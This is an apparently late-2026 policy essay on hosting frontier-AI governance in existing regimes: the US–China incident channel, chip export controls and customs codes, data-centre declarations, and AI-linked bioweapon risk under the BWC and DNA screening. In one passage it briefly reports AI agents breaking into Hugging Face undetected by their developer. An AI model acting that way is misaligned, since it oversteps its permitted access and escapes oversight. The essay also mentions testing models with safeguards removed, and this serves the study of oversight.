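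In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the Russian state news report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). Each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the next session was set for 27 November and that preparations would again take place under the trade consultations.

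At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The Chinese summary did not mention specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*), although Bessent said the leaders had agreed on one such limit. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), no one had explained what Trump's "joint guardrails" would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

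The incident channel is just as undefined. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security before the September summit, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The published terms do not limit training, the release of model weights or military use, and they do not provide for inspections.

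Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to that link in a 1963 memorandum that specified the equipment and the cable route. The link carried written messages, and leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. An AI channel would need more than working equipment, because a government may not know that an incident has happened.

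Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese companies do not currently provide the information an AI safety channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House does not require them to notify regulators either. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and has no central body devoted to AI safety.

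If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in the July attack, Beijing might have discovered it and asked Washington about it within days. But OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, so an honest American official could have said only that the government did not know. In a crisis, Beijing might not have believed that answer. Requiring companies to report unexplained activity early would improve the channel more than a faster phone line would.

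The dialogue is a modest example of attachment, since the two governments added AI to trade talks that already had leaders, staff and a calendar. This fits the idea that governments try familiar institutions before they build new ones. The membership is also right, because the two states that matter most are present and no third country can block them. But the trade talks have no tools for making AI safer, and the governments have added AI as a topic of discussion without adopting a rule on it.

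Using the trade talks to discuss AI also exposes that discussion to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' trade truce expires in January. If the trade talks collapse, the governments will have to decide whether to keep talking about AI separately. But because the same officials handle both subjects, they can trade concessions between them, which AI safety specialists could not do.

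The US government does not want the dialogue to become a regulator. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What to build if no host fits

Huw Roberts and co-authors, in *Global AI governance* (2024), favour strengthening existing institutions and coordinating them better. They think this is more realistic than creating a new central body, because they doubt that rival powers would give one much authority. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick reach a similar view in the Carnegie Endowment paper, arguing that different problems need groups with different members. Nearly every country might join a body that shares the benefits of AI, while a few countries with advanced models could move faster on testing them. Such groups can also start with voluntary commitments.

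Their main example is climate change, where the UN climate treaty, the Montreal Protocol, development banks and scientific panels each address part of the problem. They also acknowledge that rules for cyberspace became badly fragmented because the major powers disagreed. Cyberspace is the more worrying precedent for frontier AI, since the same powers disagree about AI. Stronger institutions would help with tasks within their mandates, such as setting standards or checking shipments, but none could order a developer to stop work on a model the developer could not control.

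The framework convention that Villalobos and Maas favour would have an advantage over the four candidates, because negotiators could choose suitable members, tools and voting rules from the start, in effect designing it for later attachments. It would still need American consent, and the White House has rejected what Kratsios called "a globalist scheme of control".

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Companies that trained models above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Governments that disagree about the evidence could sign the same treaty, because those that think the danger is small would expect few pauses and those that think it is large would expect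 protection.

Governments would find the conditional treaty hard to accept once auditors called for a pause. In the earlier example, continuing was worth 10 units to each of two rival states. If a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will have to stop under the treaty, its expected loss from signing is 1 unit (10 × 0.1). Once the auditors call for a pause, the loss is the full 10 units, and the government has a strong reason to dispute the result. It might be right to do so, since tests of AI systems are often unreliable. The conditional treaty makes signing easier but postpones much of the conflict until the models are more powerful.

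Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, expects little from international agreement. Events in 2026 considerably support that view. Russia delayed the autonomous-weapons talks with a procedural objection, and Washington tightened chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Domestic laws, company safeguards and better defences against cyberattacks do not require a rival's consent, but they cannot assure a government that its rival is also holding back.

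Governments could strengthen existing bodies and improve domestic defences now without giving up on a framework convention. The incident channel needs domestic reporting laws anyway, and those laws would also give auditors under a later treaty some of the records they need. These positions conflict mainly over diplomatic effort, because a government with few AI specialists may be unable to support a new treaty, several existing bodies and a bilateral dialogue at once.

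### The strong claim and the weak claim

Whether any existing treaty could ever take on frontier AI as a whole depends on how much a treaty can change and still count as the same treaty. IAEA members could in principle add AI to the agency's statute, hire computer engineers and persuade the United States and China to accept inspections, and international law does not forbid this. If such an extensive change counts as attaching AI to an existing treaty, then at least one treaty could take it on. If it instead counts as creating a new regime within an existing organization, the claim that no treaty could do so is true, but mostly by definition.

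The Kigali Amendment helps show how much a treaty can change and still be worth adapting, because the parties kept their existing panels, fund and licensing system. An IAEA that governed AI would keep its building, its members and some experience of confidential inspections, but its inspectors would have to measure almost entirely different things. Adapting the agency would therefore have little advantage over founding a new one.

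The present scores are also poor evidence of what will be possible later. India rejected limits on HFCs in 2009 and accepted them in 2016, after the market and the terms had changed. A serious AI disaster or a reliable way to inspect data centres could change governments' positions even faster.

The weak claim, that no existing treaty is a suitable host now, is much better supported. A suitable host would need the United States and China as members, a mandate over civilian and military AI, inspectors who could enter data centres, and a way to act when one member objected. None of the four candidates meets more than a small part of these requirements. The chemical and biological weapons conventions cover only some of the dangers. The convention now hosting the autonomous-weapons talks covers only some weapons and works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

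The UN Security Council is perhaps the best counterexample. Under the UN Charter, it can bind every UN member within days, and in 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could impose similar duties on AI if its members agreed that the danger threatened international peace. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, so the Council could restrict other countries' AI more easily than theirs.

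The dialogue between the United States and China may eventually become a better host than any of these, because it includes the two necessary states and needs no one else's approval. It would first need a definition of an incident, a duty on companies to report incidents, and officials on each side with the authority to investigate a warning. Rules on training or military use would require more, including a way for each country to check the other's compliance.

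## Attaching computing hardware to export-control and customs regimes

Part of the problem may fit an existing regime even though frontier AI as a whole does not. Hardware is the obvious part to try, because a few companies make most advanced AI chips and governments can count the chips. Governments could license exports of these chips, make traders report them, or make the owners of large data centres declare how many chips they have. They could do this without regulating which models people train or release.

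American officials have already separated chips from model weights in export controls. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of both advanced chips and the weights of some models. The government later said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 replaced it with one that drops the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Two existing regimes deal with trade in hardware. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates national export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The Harmonized System supplies the codes that customs officers use to classify goods.

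### How an item reaches the Wassenaar list

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In the 1990s its 17 members decided to replace it, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was agreed in December 1995 (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*). Russia joined, but China does not participate, and neither does Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

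The Wassenaar Arrangement is a political commitment, not a treaty. Its founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), sets the aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods. Participants agree on lists of items to control, but each government decides for itself whether to allow a particular sale.

A new item on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists starts as a proposal that experts discuss in working groups. The participating governments then decide by consensus at a yearly meeting, usually in December, and publish the revised lists. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that the lists have no effect on exporters until each government puts them into national law.

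That last step can take most of a year. The participants updated their lists on 3 and 4 December 2025. The European Commission announced the matching EU list in September 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then had two months to object, and the list took effect on 20 November.

### Who agreed on the recent chip rules

The latest changes made by consensus mostly relaxed controls. Rechargeable battery cells, for example, now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The Wassenaar list has long covered some high-performance computers based on their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, but AI chips mostly compute with shorter numbers.

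The new controls on AI chips came from smaller groups of states. Russia has blocked updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and seven EU countries responded with national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. In May 2025 EU members accepted commitments outside the consensus procedure, which allowed the Commission to add the blocked items to EU law. They accepted more in April 2026. Britain adopted similar entries in December 2025.

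Both the EU and the United States measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Since 2025 the EU has required export licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. It now also requires them for data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 therefore needs a licence if its area is 400 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.5, but not if its area is 600 square millimetres, which gives a density of 5.

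Russia has a practical reason to keep blocking such entries. EU sanctions ban selling Russia almost anything on the dual-use list, so a new entry Russia accepted at Wassenaar would normally add to the products it cannot buy from Europe.

### Chip export policy in late 2026

The United States loosened its export controls on China in January 2026 and tightened them in November. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in January officials began reviewing applications to export chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. Exporters first had to have the chips tested in the United States, and a 25 per cent tariff applied to such chips if they entered the country on their way to customers elsewhere.

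The November rule targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates that limit to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The same limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions.

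The rule could hurt China if the US government enforces it well. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

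China objected to the rule, and it has export controls of its own. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports. Under a tacit bargain between the two governments, Washington held off on new technology restrictions and Beijing kept allowing exports of critical minerals.

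European policy is milder than American policy. An EU licence requirement restricts exports without banning them, and a standing authorisation lets exporters send many listed goods to the United States, Japan, Britain and several other countries.

### Denying a rival and limiting a shared risk

An export control keeps a technology from others, whereas the Montreal Protocol also limits the countries that wrote it. In the earlier example of two rival states, when the expected loss from one programme is 10, each state gets 0 if both stop. If an embargo forced only one state to stop, that state would get −15 and its rival would get 5. The embargo may be sensible for the state that imposes it, but the other state has no reason to help run it.

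In practice, embargoes slow a programme without stopping it, and they encourage the target to make its own chips. Shares in the Chinese chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9 per cent the day after Washington announced the November rule.

Wassenaar is less openly aimed at denying technology to rival states than COCOM was, since it admitted Russia and is open in principle to any state that meets its criteria. But it cannot easily both restrict chip sales to China and limit a risk that China and the United States share. If China joined, it could veto the restrictions, so the United States would have little reason to admit it. If China stays out, the arrangement cannot limit the shared risk.

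Governments can restrict a rival's access to chips and still reach agreements with it on AI risks, provided the two are handled separately. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, yet the two leaders still agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. That understanding did not require China to disclose where its chips were, as a chip register would. Chinese officials could reasonably expect the Americans to use a register to find the next loophole in their export controls.

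### Customs codes for AI hardware

A customs code doesn't prohibit anything, so it may be easier for China to accept. The World Customs Organization (WCO) runs the Harmonized System of customs codes, which more than 200 countries and economies use, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the Harmonized System and the upcoming HS 2028 changes* (2026). The first six digits of a code mean the same thing everywhere, and each country may add more digits.

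The shared customs codes are currently too broad to count AI chips separately. Servers and boards fall under headings such as 8473.30, which covers computer parts and accessories, so an AI accelerator can appear in the same total as parts for an office computer. The United States has a ten-digit export code for graphics processors, but it also covers gaming chips. Trade data also obscure the main producer. World Trade Atlas (2026) notes that one widely used database lists Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia".

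The WCO can give a product its own code without evidence that the product is dangerous. Electric toothbrushes will get one in the edition that takes effect in January 2028 because trade in them has grown, according to the WCO's *Correlation Tables HS 2022*. Codes can also support treaties. The 2022 edition added codes for HFCs after the Kigali Amendment, and the 2028 edition will separate kinds of plastic waste to match the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, whose parties extended their rules on plastic in 2019.

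If AI accelerators had their own customs code, governments could compare their trade records. Suppose Taiwan recorded 50,000 accelerators leaving for Malaysia and Malaysia recorded 30,000 arriving. Officials would know that either 20,000 had gone somewhere else or someone had filled in a form wrongly. They could not make this comparison for chips that never cross a border, such as Huawei accelerators made and used in China.

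The timetable for adding AI hardware to the Harmonized System is poor. The WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* does not mention AI hardware in its summary of the main changes, and the next edition is due in 2033. The US International Trade Commission asked for proposals for the 2033 edition in December 2025. Any party to the Harmonized System convention can block an amendment by objecting within six months.

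Individual countries can act before the shared code is revised. The American tariff order of January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), uses three broad headings but applies the tariff only to chips within certain ranges of total processing performance (TPP) and memory speed. Customs officers can therefore work with a technical definition. But the ranges cover only a few products, and a shared code that used them would be out of date long before its next edition.

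### A declaration for one data centre

Neither the export-control regime nor the customs regime gives governments a way to monitor a data centre after its chips arrive. A duty to declare large data centres would need a separate agreement, perhaps through the US–China dialogue.

Negotiators would first have to choose a threshold, and current American rules suggest two very different ones. The tariff order defines a US data centre as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, enough for about 77,000 H100s before cooling. The November limit of 12 million TPP is about a hundredth of those chips' computing capacity. The higher threshold would be easier to administer, but it would miss the 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which drew only 41 megawatts.

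Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, would exceed either threshold. The AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened it in 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they would draw 130 megawatts, or about 156 megawatts if cooling adds a fifth. The owner might declare the site's location, power supply, number of chips and main users.

| Declaration | What outsiders could confirm | What they could not confirm |
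|---|---|---|
| Location and owner | The building, from satellite images and local permits | Who rents computing power inside |
| Power supply | Substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment | How much of the power goes to AI chips |
| 100,000 H100s | Whether the number is plausible, from power use and sales records | The exact number, or whether some are newer chips |
| Main uses | Almost nothing | Whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or doing military work |

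Outside observers have already corrected the public's understanding of this site. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published thermal images showing 33 gas turbines giving off heat there, although the company had applied for a permit for 15.

A chip count based on power use would be rough. If outsiders estimated that a site used between 120 and 160 megawatts, they could infer that it held between 77,000 and 103,000 H100s. If it actually held 100,000, they would detect a false declaration of 50,000 but not one of 90,000. The 10,000 undeclared chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, three times the training threshold in the EU AI Act. Sales records would narrow the range, and American suppliers already have to file monthly reports of product, quantity and total processing performance (TPP) for some shipments to US-owned companies abroad.

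Declarations would also need quick updates, since xAI says it doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in about three months. Checking how the owner uses the chips would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building, and methods for doing this without exposing other secrets are still experimental.

The declaration would apply equally to American and Chinese sites, unlike an export ban. The United States would probably have more to declare, because its companies own most of the world's AI chips. It would have to decide whether knowing about China's largest sites was worth giving China an official inventory of American ones.

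### Scores for two hosts

The table shows scores, as of late November 2026, for chip licensing under Wassenaar and new chip codes in the Harmonized System. The last three rows give the results for attaching frontier AI as a whole to the four candidate hosts examined earlier.

| Condition | Frontier AI as a whole | Chip licensing under Wassenaar | Chip codes in the Harmonized System |
|---|---|---|---|
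| Affordable restraint | Not met | Not met: China would lose access to chips and get no matching restraint in return | Met: a code restricts no sales |
| Revision as fast as the problem | Not met | Not met: yearly reviews exist, but Russia blocks new entries | Partly met: the next free edition is 2033, but countries can add digits sooner |
| Agreed evidence of harm | Partly met | Partly met: Western governments treat the chips as sensitive, and others object | Met: growing trade is enough |
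| Countable control point in few hands | Partly met | Met for new chips | Partly met: codes miss chips that stay in the country that made them |
| Definable scope | Not met | Met: a data sheet gives the figures for TPP | Partly met: chips also travel inside boards and servers |
| Shared cause or negative spillover | Met by one of four hosts | Partly met: AI chips are dual-use goods, but the arrangement did not create the problem | Not met: customs cooperation does little to increase AI risk |
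| Tools that act on the causes | Partly met at best | Partly met: licences cover exports, not domestic use | Partly met: codes count chips but do not limit them |
| Mandate, membership and decision rule | Partly met at best | Not met: China is outside and Russia has a veto | Partly met: China and the United States are both parties, but either can object |

Computing hardware is easier to attach to an existing regime than frontier AI as a whole, mainly because it is easier to define and count. The choice of regime matters just as much. The Wassenaar Arrangement has stronger tools than the Harmonized System, but its members cannot agree to use them, and the state most affected is not a member. The Harmonized System has the right members because membership requires little of them.

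### The smallest feasible attachment

Creating two customs codes looks feasible, one for data-centre AI accelerators and one for servers that contain them. The main exporting and importing countries could add matching digits to their national codes now and propose shared codes for 2033. They could define the goods as those designed for data centres, as the EU partly does, and record total processing performance (TPP) separately so that a new generation of chips would not require a new code.

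The most serious objection is that the count would do more to enforce the American embargo than to reduce any shared risk. Matching records from Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia would help investigators find smuggled chips, and China would know this when deciding whether to object. Publishing every country's totals would make the arrangement fairer, since China could also see how many chips its rivals were importing. China might still refuse to take part, and the other countries' figures would then cover chips crossing their own borders but not China's domestic production, which the embargo encourages.

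## Attaching AI-related biological risk to biosecurity regimes

Counting chips would mostly help the countries that already restrict chip sales. Governments have more reason to cooperate against biological weapons, because a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it and almost every state has already promised not to make them. AI-related biological risk is the chance that AI helps people obtain or design biological weapons. A novice might use a model to learn how to make a known pathogen, or a skilled team might use one to design a new one.

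Governments and companies could reduce this risk at several points. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and protect the weights from theft. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their orders, and governments can require export licenses for laboratory equipment. Checks on DNA orders and equipment exports would still work if someone used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

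### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to complete five tasks resembling the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

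The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By that estimate, if 20 in 100 novices could complete a task without AI, about 28 could with it, though the plausible range is 15 to 52.

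The models often gave wrong answers when a task required them to analyse DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices did much better with AI when they worked only on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI helped novices outperform people who had only the internet, and even experts. Many biologists explain such gaps between computer and laboratory results by tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire in the laboratory. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult procedures, but biological work can also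 require keeping organisms alive, which bomb-making does not.

The trial is already out of date because it ended in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and no published laboratory trial has tested novices with the models of 2026. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such experiments can take months to plan and run. Governments that wait for laboratory results will therefore usually judge models that developers have already replaced.

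### What developers say about their own models

Developers publish system cards that describe a model's capabilities and risks, and they compare test results with thresholds they have set themselves. OpenAI treats its recent models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, whose system card came out in February 2026, as "High" in biology. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied the level in 2025 as a precaution, without definite evidence that a model had reached it.

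Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

These statements are compatible with the trial, because a model can help a trained team without enabling a beginner to finish the work. But a government cannot use them to rank the models, because they are the companies' own judgements and the two thresholds describe different dangers. Independent studies are also hard to compare. Gupta et al. (2026) point out that existing evaluations differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what they compare AI with and how they score the results.

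In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) doubts that better designs would change much. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and are as likely to infect the attacker as the target. AI does not remove those difficulties. But his account of past attacks omits the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. An attacker who does not expect to survive may also care little about infection.

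### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to The Washington Times (2025), is the obvious treaty to which AI-related biological risk could be attached. Because of its general-purpose criterion, the convention's ban covers pathogens designed with AI as fully as natural ones.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a ban on AI bioweapons to the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*). The ban would mostly repeat what parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have already promised. Amodei's other requests would add more. They include common standards for testing models and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*).

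The convention has no inspectorate to check whether governments comply. States spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States refused to support the text. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the present convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". Some specialists think true verification may be impossible because peaceful and hostile work look alike.

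The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme for years, which showed how much a state could hide.

Mistaken suspicion can also be dangerous. Lewis gives the example of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the United States bombed in 1998 after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show it was making weapons. He calls the suspected weapons biological, but American officials suspected the plant of making an ingredient for nerve gas. The example still shows why governments might want inspectors to visit a building before anyone acts on remote evidence.

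### Five days left to agree

The parties set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention. The group's ninth session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. By the end, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The figure had been about 60 per cent at the start of February.

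That percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they are. Delegates can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and in August some of them reopened wording they had accepted in informal meetings. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. The unresolved paragraphs include those on export restrictions and on whether future bodies must also work by consensus.

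The group has five working days left, all in its last session, which UNODA, the UN disarmament office, has scheduled for 7–11 December. The parties' annual meeting follows on 14–16 December and is supposed to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the previous review conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

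If the parties agree, they will create a scientific advisory mechanism with a committee of up to 25 experts. It would report every year and could form temporary groups on particular topics, which could include AI. In August the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, pointed to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design new viruses. Lewis notes that those viruses attack only bacteria.

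The review conference would also create a group to discuss compliance and verification. Even if everything goes well, the parties will only be restarting the verification debate in 2027, 26 years after the last attempt collapsed.

The parties have also struggled with routine business. A dispute over rules of procedure kept them from holding a substantive annual meeting in 2025, and CBW Events reported that they had not properly discussed budgets or membership since the 2022 review conference.

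### The American proposal for AI verification

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Their support for verification was unexpected because both governments have often obstructed efforts to strengthen the convention.

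Little seems to have followed the speech. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, found no official text of it on American government sites and suggested that other agencies might not have agreed to some of its policy comments. Fluegel found no further action by December. At the working group's February session, American delegates wanted to limit verification to the convention's basic ban and its duty to destroy stocks, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many other delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the Americans raised questions about making verification legally binding.

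The White House may also lack the staff to develop such a plan. It had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's presidency but now relies on a small group that includes a part-time employee of a research institute, according to a Washington Post article summarised in UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026). The same article says that the administration has become more concerned about AI and biology in recent months.

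An AI system could still be useful under the present rules. Parties are supposed to report each year on their laboratories and vaccine plants, and software could translate these reports and compare them with scientific papers and trade records. But if it found an undeclared laboratory, nobody would have the right to go inside. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that better comparison could increase trust but could not create a verification regime that the parties have not accepted.

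### Export lists and chemical inspectors

The Australia Group has more practical tools than the BWC but far fewer members. Governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with imported materials. Its 42 countries and the European Union agree on lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, and each government licenses its own exports. The lists cover some DNA synthesisers, and in 2021 the group added certain software for designing and building genetic material with them, so it has a precedent for controlling a digital tool.

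It would be harder to list a general-purpose AI model. The 2021 entry covers specialised software, whereas a general model helps with biology among many other subjects. An export licence also cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. The group might be able to list a specialised model for designing pathogens, but many such models come from universities that publish their work openly.

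China and Russia are outside the Australia Group, and several developing countries resent its controls. That resentment also affects the BWC, whose Article X calls for the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries want a right to challenge refused exports, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the most contested issues of the August session. Australia Group restrictions on AI tools could make consensus in Geneva even harder to reach.

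The OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has the inspectors and laboratories that the BWC lacks. Its mandate covers toxins but not viruses or bacteria. It held a conference on AI in Morocco in 2024, and its scientific advisers have since set up a temporary group on the subject. Much of this work concerns how AI could help the organisation, for instance by identifying unknown chemicals in a sample.

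The OPCW's Director-General spoke at an October 2026 conference in London that covered AI in chemical analysis. An American defence official told the same audience that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry and drones were rapidly making chemical weapons easier to acquire and use, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. The OPCW could share its inspection experience with the BWC, but its members would have to rewrite its mandate before it could inspect a virology laboratory.

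### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still has to turn the design into physical material. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, so these companies are a control point outside the AI model. A careful company screens an order as follows:

1. The customer submits the DNA sequence and gives a name, an institution and a delivery address.
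2. The company checks that the customer is real and has a plausible reason to buy the material.
3. Software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
4. If the software finds a match, a specialist decides whether it is a real concern or a sequence that harmless organisms share.
5. For a real concern, the company asks about the purpose of the work and any permits it needs.
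6. The company fills or refuses the order, keeps a record and reports suspicious requests to the authorities.

Screening does not require knowing whether the customer used AI. It also combines evidence of exactly what material someone wants with evidence of who they are, and an AI developer rarely has both.

Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. At the start of 2026, however, none of the three jurisdictions in the table required every supplier to screen every order.

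| Jurisdiction or body | Main text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal framework of 2024, under revision since May 2025 | Applies through conditions on federal research money |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Would bind suppliers if the Parliament and the Council adopt it |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
| International Organization for Standardization | ISO 20688-2, published in 2024 | Binding only where a law or contract requires it |

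The American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His administration's AI Action Plan that July again called for a funding condition and for a way to share information about suspicious customers. Even a strict funding condition would not cover a private buyer who used a supplier with no federally funded customers.

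The ISO standard gives governments a text they could adopt without negotiating a new one. It covers the production and quality of synthetic genes and includes requirements for screening sequences and customers. China and Russia both have national members in ISO.

AI may weaken screening as well as make it more necessary. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some harmful proteins redesigned with AI. The team worked with software suppliers on an update before publishing, which improved detection considerably but left it incomplete. Companies can therefore respond quickly if someone tells them about a weakness.

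The other threat to screening is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA. As these machines improve, governments will have to ensure that manufacturers build checks into them and know who buys them.

### How the piece scores under the BWC

The table shows scores, as of late November 2026, for two ways of using the BWC as a host treaty. The parties could agree to require safeguards on AI models, or to require each government to make DNA suppliers screen orders.

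| Condition | Safeguards on AI models | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable restraint | Partly met: blocking dangerous requests costs little, but some legitimate biologists lose help and open-weight developers would have to hold models back | Met: many large suppliers already pay for it |
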